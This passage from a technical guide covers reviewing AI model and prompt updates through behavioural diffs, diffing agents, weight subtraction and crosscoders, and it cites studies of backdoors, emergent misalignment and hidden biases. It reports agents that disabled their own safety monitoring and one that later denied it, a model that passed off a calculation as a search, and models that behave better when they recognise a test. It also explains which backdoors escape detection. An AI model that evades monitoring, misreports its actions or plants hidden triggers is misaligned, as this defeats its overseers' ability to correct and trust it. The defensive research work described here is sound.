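For the smallest model, the losses from removing each part of the prompt separately add up almost exactly to the total loss. For the largest, they add up to less than half of it, probably because the three remaining parts largely made up for the missing one. Someone who had tested lines one at a time on the small model would have had no reason to suspect interactions, and would then have badly underestimated the prompt's effect on the large model.

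Interactions between parts of a prompt can even reverse the direction of a part's effect. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) built up a prompt for a small model one part at a time. Two of the parts lowered accuracy when added, but removing any single part from the finished prompt also lowered it.

Testing every combination of lines is impossible. Testing each line of a 40-line prompt separately takes 40 tests, but the prompt has 780 pairs of lines and about a trillion combinations. A reviewer can start by comparing the whole old prompt with the whole new one, then remove entire sections, and then test pairs of lines that deal with the same subject, such as length. Anthropic says its length limits did damage in combination with other prompt changes. The 3% is therefore the effect of that line in that prompt, and the same line might do more or less harm in another.

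### Finding out who changed a prompt and why

Some system prompt edits never go through review. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. According to The Decoder, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt early that morning. In February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, the company had given a similar explanation and blamed a former OpenAI employee.

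xAI already had a review process for prompts, but the person who made the May edit got around it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that its automatic systems missed. It didn't explain how the person had obtained such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Users had found the problem by reading Grok's replies.

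Publishing the prompts helps people follow approved changes, but it would do little against another edit like the one in May, because someone who changes the running prompt directly leaves the copy on GitHub as it was. To catch such an edit, the server has to compare the prompt it is using with the approved version, for instance using a hash, and raise an alarm if they differ. It also needs a log of who made each change and who approved it, which the person making the change can't alter. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI's models weakened internal safety monitoring during their tasks and that one later denied it, so the log has to cover changes by software as well as by staff.

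Even approved changes often lack a stated reason. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 software projects on GitHub. Only 204 of the 931 commit messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts", which leaves about one commit message in fifteen with anything specific about the prompt.

Paixão and colleagues searched more widely for developers' reasons, reading the discussions and bug reports attached to each change as well as the commit messages. They covered the four agents in their study whose code is public, which excludes Claude Code. Developers gave some reason for 90% of the changes, but they explained why the instructions themselves had changed in only 48% of cases. In the other 42%, they explained only the accompanying work on the code, such as a new feature. Changes lacked a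 reason 7% of the time when they went through a pull request, in which colleagues can discuss an edit before accepting it, and 38% of the time when they didn't. Developers seldom mentioned safety, even when explaining changes to rules about permissions and risky operations (two of 24).

A stated reason for a change helps a reviewer notice what the editor forgot. In one project that Tafreshipour and colleagues examined, a prompt told the model to write code in chunks of 400 lines. A developer changed the number to 150 but left a later line asking for the next 400. The diff shows only the changed number, so it doesn't reveal the contradiction with the later line. A reviewer who knew that the developer wanted smaller chunks could have searched the rest of the prompt for the old number. Running the old and new prompts would be a more direct check, but of the 101 projects with documented prompt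 changes, only 7 had suitable tests or example inputs that the researchers could run.

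## Finding differences in behaviour between two versions

A behavioural diff is a list of systematic differences in what two versions of a model do when run on the same inputs. Ordinary tests check for problems that somebody has already thought of, so they can miss new ones, such as GPT-4o's excessive flattery after an update in 2025. A behavioural diff doesn't require anyone to anticipate the problem. The travel insurer's reviewer could use one to learn whether the new model still gives the filing deadline and whether it has begun to guess how much a claim will pay.

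If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the insurer can still compare the new version's answers with the 60 it saved, but those cover only the questions that seemed important in September.

### Comparing answers to the same prompts

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a method that needs only the text of the answers, so it works on closed models:

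1. Collect one answer from each model to the same 1,000 prompts. The prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Show each pair of answers to a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ask it to list the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
3. Replace the models' names with a neutral placeholder and group the descriptions by meaning. The placeholder puts "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" in the same group, where they can cancel out.
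4. Ask Gemini to summarise each group as a single hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
5. Assign the hypothesis to whichever model most of the descriptions named. Discard the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.
6. Ask a judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check each hypothesis against the original answers and drop any that don't fit. Then test the rest on answers to 500 new prompts. The judge sees each pair in random order, doesn't know which model the hypothesis names, and picks the first answer, the second or neither.

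The last step produces two measures for each hypothesis:

frequency = (right + wrong) / n

accuracy = right / (right + wrong)

Here n is the number of pairs, "right" counts the pairs where the judge picked the model that the hypothesis names, and "wrong" counts those where it picked the other model. Suppose the hypothesis is that the insurer's new model leaves out deadlines. If the judge picks the new model in 40 of 500 pairs, the old model in 10 and neither in 450, the frequency is 10% (50 of 500) and the accuracy is 80% (40 of 50). Picking between the two models at random would give an accuracy of about 50%.

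Earlier work used a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A difference that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the same model scores 0.1. So does one that appears in every pair but points to the right model only 55% of the time. A reviewer would want to know about the first and could probably ignore the second.

Kempf and colleagues tried the method on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025, and found differences that Google had not documented. The preview used more tables, headings and mathematical notation, while the stable version wrote more continuous prose. The researchers then counted the tables directly and found them in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's. The share of replies with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. If the insurer's help desk displays plain text,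 a customer who gets a table will see rows of vertical bars and hyphens.

The hypotheses about Gemini had an average accuracy of 63.4%, compared with more than 87% for those about models that researchers had deliberately altered. Successive versions of a real product can evidently differ in subtler ways than laboratory examples do, so a reviewer should expect more of the findings to be doubtful.

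### A variant that uses a sparse autoencoder

Kempf and colleagues compared their method with one that uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as a table or a refusal. Researchers usually apply the tool to the model they are studying, but Kempf and colleagues applied it to a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, as it read the answers of the two models being compared. If a feature is active in many more of one model's answers than the other's, Gemini turns it into a hypothesis about how the two models differ.

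The two methods were about equally accurate, but they described the same change differently.

| Models compared | Grouping descriptions | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The preview uses tables to organise information | The preview uses more vertical bars and hyphens |
| Qwen before and after training on risky financial advice | The new model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | The new model uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts |

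Most reviewers will find the middle column more useful. The judge also accepted more of that method's hypotheses, and only that method detected that the altered Qwen model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The sparse autoencoder is better at finding small differences in format, which matter when another program reads the output.

### Two altered models with known differences

The Qwen model in the table was a test case for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In the best-known example, from 2025, researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to a wider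 set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early usually prevented it. The risk is still a good reason to compare behaviour broadly after any retraining, because the people who trained the model on code would have had no reason to test what it says about dictators.

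Kempf and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the altered Qwen gave harmful advice. It applied to 17 of the 500 pairs (a frequency of 3.4%), and the judge picked the altered model in all 17 (an accuracy of 100%). A judge that was guessing would do this about once in 131,000 attempts, so the difference is real even though the number of cases is small.

The 3.4% is easy to misread because it is a share of all WildChat prompts, most of which presumably gave the model little opportunity for harmful advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that similar training raised another model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The models were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the choice of questions can clearly change the rate a great deal. The 3.4% also doesn't show how many of the bad answers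 were about topics other than money, and the misalignment is emergent only if it extends to those topics.

Describing the bad answers is also more useful than reporting only their rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in entirely different ways. If an update replaced one kind of bad answer with another, the rate might not change.

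The second altered model was a version of Google's Gemma that researchers had trained to assume, without mentioning it, that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this. They reported instead that the altered model wrote shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, which was true but not what the researchers were looking for.

Kempf and colleagues investigated why. The altered model did make the assumption when they asked what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing it. The researchers collected 200 answers to each of these from both the original and the altered model, and found the assumption in fewer than 7% of either model's answers, with no significant difference between them. They also searched almost 20,000 WildChat prompts and found 513 that seemed especially suitable, but the result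 was the same.

One of the prompts asked for an article on staying safe in Morocco. In 30% of its answers, the altered model addressed the reader as a woman, for instance by advising her to be careful about how she dressed. A travel insurer whose customers ask about safety abroad would want to know this, and would be more likely to find out by testing the model on those customers' questions than on a general collection with few questions about travel.

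### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts can't follow up a clue. In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team built "diffing agents" that can. Each agent is a language model with instructions to find a systematic difference between two others, and it works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a simple prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday, and the assumption that the two models are identical.
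2. It sends prompts of its own to both models, and can request up to five answers from each model at a time. It sees the answers but not the models' reasoning.
3. If it notices a pattern, it tries other prompts, including some chosen to prove the pattern wrong.
4. After at most ten turns, it reports one difference, with evidence, or reports that it found none.

The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the most interesting findings. One was that, in stories about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names and sex of its heroes. Another, more relevant to safety, was that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused all the dangerous requests with a stock phrase, but its successor sometimes complied. The team spot-checked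 its findings and considers them sound.

To measure the agent's reliability, the team first gave it two copies of the same model, and it rarely reported a difference. The team then planted changes by giving one copy a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition. The agent detected these changes fairly well, as these examples show.

| Planted change | Agent's finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
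| Answers in French if the prompt has fewer than 30 words | Answers in French if the prompt has fewer than about 175 characters | Change and condition both correct |
| British spelling if the prompt is in English | British spelling in general | Change correct, condition partly correct |
| British spelling if the prompt contains spelling mistakes | A different answer to "Are you Gemini?" | Both missed |

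In these tests, the agent was better at identifying what had changed than the conditions under which the change appeared. The team cautions that this may depend on the changes and conditions it chose. If the pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for reviewers, because a change is hard to test for without knowing what triggers it. Suppose an agent reports that the insurer's new model omits filing deadlines, but the model does so only for customers who write in Spanish. A reviewer who checks the finding in English will see nothing wrong and may dismiss it as a false alarm.

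The team also compared the diffing agent with a nearly identical agent that could question only the altered model. The planted changes were subtler this time, such as making answers about 10% longer, and the team made them by having the model rewrite its own answers. The diffing agent almost always did better, which is unsurprising, since an agent can't tell that an answer is 10% longer than usual without seeing the usual length. In one test, the altered model indented Python code differently if the prompt mentioned an animal. The diffing agent noticed the indentation but not the condition, while the other agent reported that the model named every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby. That report may well be true, but it is no reason to reconsider an approval if the old version did the same.

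The diffing agent also failed to find the altered Gemma model's assumption about the user's sex, although a question about wedding clothes could have revealed it. The team attributes the failure to the altered model rather than the agent, because training had also made the model's answers shorter, plainer and generally worse, and these differences were more noticeable than the intended one. The team suspects that many such test models are "slightly 'lobotomized'".

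This is a fair defence of the agent, but it won't reassure a reviewer, because a real update also changes many things at once. Each run ends with a single finding, so most of the 50 runs can end up reporting the same conspicuous change in style. A reviewer could reduce this problem by giving each new run a list of the differences already found and asking it to find a different one.

### Ruling out chance

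If all five answers from one model have some feature and none of the other model's five do, chance alone would produce such a clean split in only 2 of 252 arrangements. But answers have hundreds of features an agent might notice, and some will split cleanly by luck. The agent's instructions mention a 5% significance level, but its only tools are for sending messages and ending the conversation, so it has to judge significance informally. Google DeepMind expects that having a separate agent check each hypothesis would substantially reduce false alarms.

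Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use a stricter procedure. They group prompts by subject and have a language model propose one difference for each group, based on about 20 pairs of answers. A second model then reads answers to other prompts, one at a time and without being told which version wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the description of one version or the other. The researchers keep a proposed difference only if the scores separate the two versions, and they adjust the threshold for the number of differences tested. On average, no more than about 5% of the differences they report should be false.

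They tried this on three real changes. In one, they edited ten facts in a Llama model, including one about Tirana, the Albanian capital. The edited model began to mention Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union in answers about entertainers, and it more often justified harm or deception. A conventional test of the same traits, based on whether the model's first word was "Yes" or "No", had shown almost no change.

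Another case was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Pope and colleagues tested 135 hypotheses on prompts about personality and values, and none passed. On prompts to continue a text about a person or thing, an average of 10 out of 50 hypotheses passed. The altered model gave vaguer answers and got more facts wrong, although the effect was mild.

If the researchers had stopped after the first set of prompts, they could have concluded that removing the model's knowledge of Harry Potter had no side effects. A finding of no difference applies only to the kind of prompts used, so the reviewer should record them. Trying several kinds is cheap, at about nine cents per hypothesis.

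### How many prompts a rare behaviour needs

Some behaviours are serious even if they occur once in thousands of conversations. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in a run of 1,000 prompts is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, so more than a third of such runs would miss it. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the reviewer needs about 3 divided by the rate, which is 3,000 prompts in this case.

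| Rate of the behaviour | Chance of at least one case in 1,000 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3 million |

By the same approximation, if none of the insurer's 60 test answers contains a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

A comparison needs more than one case, though. Kempf and colleagues' method needs several similar descriptions to form a group, so a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 pairs will probably never become a hypothesis. Measuring a change in a rare behaviour is even harder. If the rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a reviewer needs about 23,500 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase with an ordinary significance test.

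Developers can come closer to numbers like these because they have real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last answer, and has the new model answer instead. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a behaviour's rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of behaviour that OpenAI could also test with its older method, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older method 54%.

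The estimates of actual rates were less dependable. The worst error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the calculation as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors arose because the test setup differed from the real product. A reviewer should therefore run both versions in the same setup, rather than compare the new version's test answers with the old version's answers to customers.

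Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. A reviewer needs to know how much the old version's rate normally fluctuates before attributing a rise to the new version.

Even testing on this scale cannot reliably detect rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the detection limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit could still occur almost 500 times a day in a product that handles 100 million messages daily.

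Outsiders can run the same kind of simulation on WildChat. Williams and colleagues did so with 100,000 conversations, and their estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Another advantage of real conversations is that models seldom recognise them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, but almost 100% of those from conventional test suites. A diffing agent's prompts may be as recognisable as those suites, and a model could behave better on them than it does with customers.

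Reviewers can also learn about rare behaviour without waiting for it to appear. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a model is to misbehave on each prompt in a small set, then extrapolates from the worst prompts to a larger set. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to show whether a problem needs attention, but not to show whether an update has doubled the risk.

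*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that two models give to every possible next token, rather than their answers. It runs both models on the same ordinary web text and counts which tokens most often gain in score. The method was tested on a model that other researchers had trained to have 52 biases and then to conceal them, and it found words related to about a third of the biases. One was "chocolate", because the model had learned to add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The method needs full token scores from both models, so it suits developers and people who study open-weight models. Someone still has to work out what behaviour the words point to.

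### Harmless differences and unreliable judges

A behavioural diff can contain an important change without drawing the reviewer's attention to it. The table shows three of the hypotheses about the altered Qwen model. The combined score is the one from earlier work, and the interest ratings, from 1 to 5, are averaged across three language models.

| Difference in the altered model | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score | Interest |
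|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| More invented or false information | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| Harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 | 2.67 |

Sorting by frequency or by the combined score puts harmful advice last, and sorting by interest moves it up only one place. The ratings also depend heavily on wording. The sparse autoencoder's description of much the same behaviour, as counter-intuitive and potentially harmful advice, scored 4.33. A reviewer would do better to sort the list by how much damage each difference could do and look at frequency only afterwards.

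Differences in style can also distort the comparison. A 68-token answer has less room for details such as a filing deadline than a 496-token one, so a judge may report a single change as two, "shorter" and "less helpful". The reviewer can check by asking both versions for answers of the same length. If the new version then includes the deadline, the problem is brevity, and a line in the system prompt may fix it.

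The judge is a language model too, and it makes mistakes. Kempf and colleagues' judge compared two answers about packing for Morocco, both of which recommended modest clothing "especially for women", and marked only one as assuming a female reader. Its instructions also told it to choose "neither" only after trying several tie-breakers, which makes it more likely to report differences that are barely there. Where a program can count something directly, as with tables, the count is more trustworthy.

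Judge errors distort the comparison most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The old version gives 10 dangerous answers in 10,000, and the new one gives 20. The judge will flag about 109 answers from the old version and 118 from the new one. That difference could easily be chance, even though the number of dangerous answers has doubled. About 200 of the 227 flagged answers are false alarms, but a person can read that many short answers in a day or so and find most of the dangerous ones.

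## Comparing the weights and internal activity of two versions

A behavioural diff shows only behaviour that some prompt brought out. Anyone with the weights of both versions can also compare those weights and the models' internal activity, and may find a change without knowing which prompt would reveal it. This matters most for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase, because an ordinary collection of prompts is unlikely to include the phrase.

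The travel insurer can't make this comparison with a closed model. If it switches to an open-weight model and pays a contractor to fine-tune it (train it further) on questions about claims, the insurer will have the weights from before and after, and can check what the contractor changed.

### What subtracting the weights shows

If two models have the same architecture, a program can subtract each weight in the old one from the matching weight in the new one. The result has as many numbers as the model has weights, and a single difference can't be interpreted on its own, because each behaviour depends on many weights that also affect other behaviours.

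A hash can show that the two files differ. Subtracting one version's weights from the other's also shows how much each layer, or stage of processing, has changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, cite several studies in which fine-tuning mostly changed the later layers. Such a result shows a reviewer where the training had its effect, but not what the effect was.

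The differences can also form patterns. Suppose a tiny layer turns two input numbers into two output numbers, and an update changes its four weights like this:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Output 2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

These look like four changes, but one rule produces them all: take input 1 plus twice input 2, then add 0.3 times the result to output 1 and 0.1 times the result to output 2. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits any such table into rules of this kind, strongest first:

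ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here ΔW is the table of differences, vᵢ is the input pattern that sets off rule i, uᵢ is the direction the rule pushes the output, and σᵢ is the rule's strength. (The ᵀ means vᵢ is written as a row.) The change is concentrated if a few rules account for most of it.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the strongest rules as alarms. They took 20 output directions from each of two tables per layer and measured how closely the model's activity lined up with them during ordinary conversations. They flagged any input that produced a measurement outside this normal range. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, the alarms caught 93% to 100% of the inputs that contained a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject, the alarms caught 36% to 95% of questions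 about the forgotten material.

They also examined public models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. The strongest directions pointed to training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. As far as they knew, nobody had documented this training. OLMo's training data is public, so they could look up the relevant examples. This kind of analysis is closer to what a returning reviewer needs than the alarms, which can't go off until somebody uses the trigger.

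### Reviewing an update from its weights

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests a situation almost identical to the insurer's. A team receives a fine-tuned model and a brief of a few sentences on what the fine-tuning should have changed. A script computes the difference between the two versions' weights, works out which words the change makes the model favour, and writes a one-page summary. A language model then reads the summary and the brief and decides whether the update does anything else that affects security.

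The main backdoor made a small programming model send web requests to the wrong address, such as billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test. One row of a summary showed that where the model was about to write "test", the update favoured "invalid". None of 22 harmless fine-tunes did this.

The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 harmless ones (2.2%). At that rate, if one update in 500 has a backdoor, a reviewer will investigate about 11 harmless updates for each backdoored one. When the brief listed the new address as intended, the model flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored updates, so its verdict depended on what the supplier had announced.

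In three updates that Bulut examined, the 16 strongest rules accounted for only 15% to 19% of the change in a typical layer's main output table, measured by the squares of their strengths. The summary therefore needed a second method that used the whole change in the last layer.

The method did worse on backdoors it wasn't designed for. It caught 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address and none of 12 that changed a single character. It also missed all 48 backdoors that Bulut added with LoRA, the lighter form of training, which a contractor might well use. When the same language model instead read a summary of how the two models' outputs differed on six example tasks, it caught 41 of those 48, and 46 of the 47 ordinary ones. Anyone who can subtract the weights can also run the models, so the insurer should start by comparing their outputs.

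*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from testing weight, activity and output comparisons on the same backdoored models. Each method produced ranked lists of words and scored better the higher it ranked a word describing the backdoor. Diff Mining, the comparison of token scores described in the previous section, did as well as any other method on ordinary backdoors. The best weight-based method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, including most of those designed to leave no trace on ordinary text. Each method failed against some deliberate attempt at concealment, so a reviewer who distrusts the supplier should use more than one.

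These scores overstate how well all the methods work, because the researchers knew which word to look for. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls. In one of them, the method had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognize, whether or not the phrase changed its behavior. A reviewer who finds a suspicious phrase in the weights should therefore type it into the model and check whether the model behaves differently.

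A reviewer still has to interpret a list of words. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) aims for a more convenient method, in which the reviewer asks about the difference in plain language and gets a plain answer. Researchers can check such answers by building pairs of models with a known difference, but the tests so far focus mostly on differences simple enough to describe in one answer.

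### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A model's weights stay the same while it runs, but its activity, the numbers it computes as it reads, changes with every token. The middle layer of a model with 8 billion weights can produce about 4,000 numbers per token. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because models seem to store more concepts than they have numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts.

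A sparse autoencoder, which Kempf and colleagues used to compare answers, can also separate the concepts inside the models being compared. It learns a dictionary of features, each a direction in the model's activity, and rebuilds the activity at each token by adding as few features as possible. If the insurer's model processes "my suitcase never arrived", the autoencoder might rebuild the activity mostly from a "luggage" feature and a "complaint" feature. The features are unnamed at first, so a person or a language model labels each one by reading the passages that activate it most.

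An autoencoder for each version would produce two dictionaries whose entries don't correspond. The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, learns a single dictionary for both. At any point in a text, a feature has one strength but two directions, one for each model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the quantity that training tries to minimise:

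L = average over x of [ Σₘ ‖xᵐ − x̂ᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖ ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | A point in a text that both models read |
| m | The model, old or new |
| xᵐ | The activity of model m at that point |
| x̂ᵐ | The crosscoder's reconstruction of that activity: the sum of fᵢ(x)dᵢᵐ over all features, plus a constant |
| fᵢ(x) | The strength of feature i, zero or more, the same for both models |
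| dᵢᵐ | The direction of feature i in model m |
| ‖ ‖ | The length of a direction, or the size of an error |
| λ | The weight of the penalty for using features |

The first part of L grows when the reconstruction is inaccurate, and the second grows when the crosscoder uses many features or strong ones. After training, the lengths show which model each feature belongs to:

rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(new)‖ / (‖dᵢ(old)‖ + ‖dᵢ(new)‖)

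A value near 0.5 means that both models share the feature. If the value is near 1, the feature seems to exist only in the new model, and if it is near 0, only in the old one. A reviewer would read the features found in only one model first, like the coloured lines in a text diff. Crosscoders can also compare more than two versions. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features through many snapshots of a model in training, which could suit a reviewer with an anchor version.

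### Why early crosscoders reported false exclusive features

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder of the original kind on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, from before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. The crosscoder listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chatbot, but most of them were in the earlier model too. The penalty in the formula caused this error in two ways.

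The crosscoder's penalty on length can shrink a weak feature to zero. Suppose a feature's strength f is 1 and its true length in one model is s. Training sets the crosscoder's length d to minimise (s − d)² + λd, which gives s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a true length of 1 in the new model becomes 0.8, while a true length of 0.15 in the old model becomes zero. The feature then looks new, although the update only strengthened it.

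The penalty can also split one shared feature into two. It adds the feature's length in the old model to its length in the new one, so a shared feature gets exactly the same total penalty as an old-only feature and a new-only feature that together represent the same thing. The reviewer then sees a deletion and an addition, as with a moved paragraph in a text diff.

Minder and colleagues looked for the false entries by measuring how much each supposedly new feature would help to reconstruct the old model's activity. They then replaced the penalty with a fixed budget, under which the crosscoder keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per token. This budget doesn't reward shrinking features, and duplicate features take up places that others could use. Most of the false features disappeared, and the remaining ones were easier to understand. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?"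 and only weakly to "When are people scared?" Others responded to false statements by the user or to particular kinds of harmful request.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues worked on another fault, which was that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated subjects. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models, so when space in the dictionary is short, an exclusive feature has to cover more material to be included. They set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared material and gave these a fifth or less of the usual penalty. In a test on a model with a known backdoor, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour.

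A simpler fix is to subtract the old model's activity from the new model's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares this method with the crosscoder on the same two Gemma models. The researchers added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the old model's activity, ran the result through the new model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the output came to the new model's. The difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder 60%. Adding the part of the difference that the crosscoder missed also closed 60%, so its dictionary lacked a lot that affected behaviour.

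In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas. They add a term to the crosscoder's objective that penalises errors in reconstructing the difference, and allow only the non-shared features to help reduce those errors. For each of ten specially trained models, this method found features that changed the relevant behaviour, while earlier crosscoders found none with a comparable effect. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead take an autoencoder trained on the old model, continue training it on the new one, and check which features change.

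### Comparing models of different architecture

Subtraction is impossible if the insurer replaces a Llama model with a Qwen model, because the two models' weights and activity don't correspond. A crosscoder can still compare them. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, first matched up the text, since "1989" may be one token in one model and two, "198" and "9", in the other. They then reserved 5% of the crosscoder's dictionary of features for each model and left 90% shared. A reserved feature can't help reconstruct the other model's activity, so the crosscoder has to use the reserved space for differences.

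They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. To test whether a feature affects behaviour, they used steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction in the model's activity while it writes.

| Feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (Qwen) | Propaganda about Tiananmen Square, a subject the model normally refused to discuss | A more truthful answer |
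| American exceptionalism (Llama) | A balanced answer became a claim of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
| Copyright refusal (GPT-OSS) | The model refused to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | The model attempted protected texts but mostly invented them |

For the two political features, they also steered both models on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. In a further test that didn't depend on the crosscoder, they trained a simple translation from one model's activity to the other's, moved each feature's direction across, and checked whether it had the same effect there. None of the main features did. This shows only that Llama has no matching direction that works in the same way. It may still contain information about the Chinese Communist Party.

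Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the exclusive features do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. Each comparison reserved about 13,100 places for such features, and they present eight with clear effects across the two comparisons. Some others had understandable labels, such as one about Native American conflicts, but steering them had no consistent effect.

The results also varied when the researchers retrained the crosscoder with different random starting points or less reserved space. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three. A reviewer who trains one crosscoder and finds nothing on a subject has therefore learned little. The copyright feature is the most encouraging result because the researchers didn't know about that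 difference in advance, whereas earlier research had led them to expect the political ones.

The method has a larger problem with ordinary updates. When Jiralerspong and Bricken tried it on a model and its fine-tuned version, early experiments produced nearly identical features for both models. The method looks better suited to a change of supplier than to a new release from the same supplier, for which a difference autoencoder is probably the better choice.

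### Traces of narrow training

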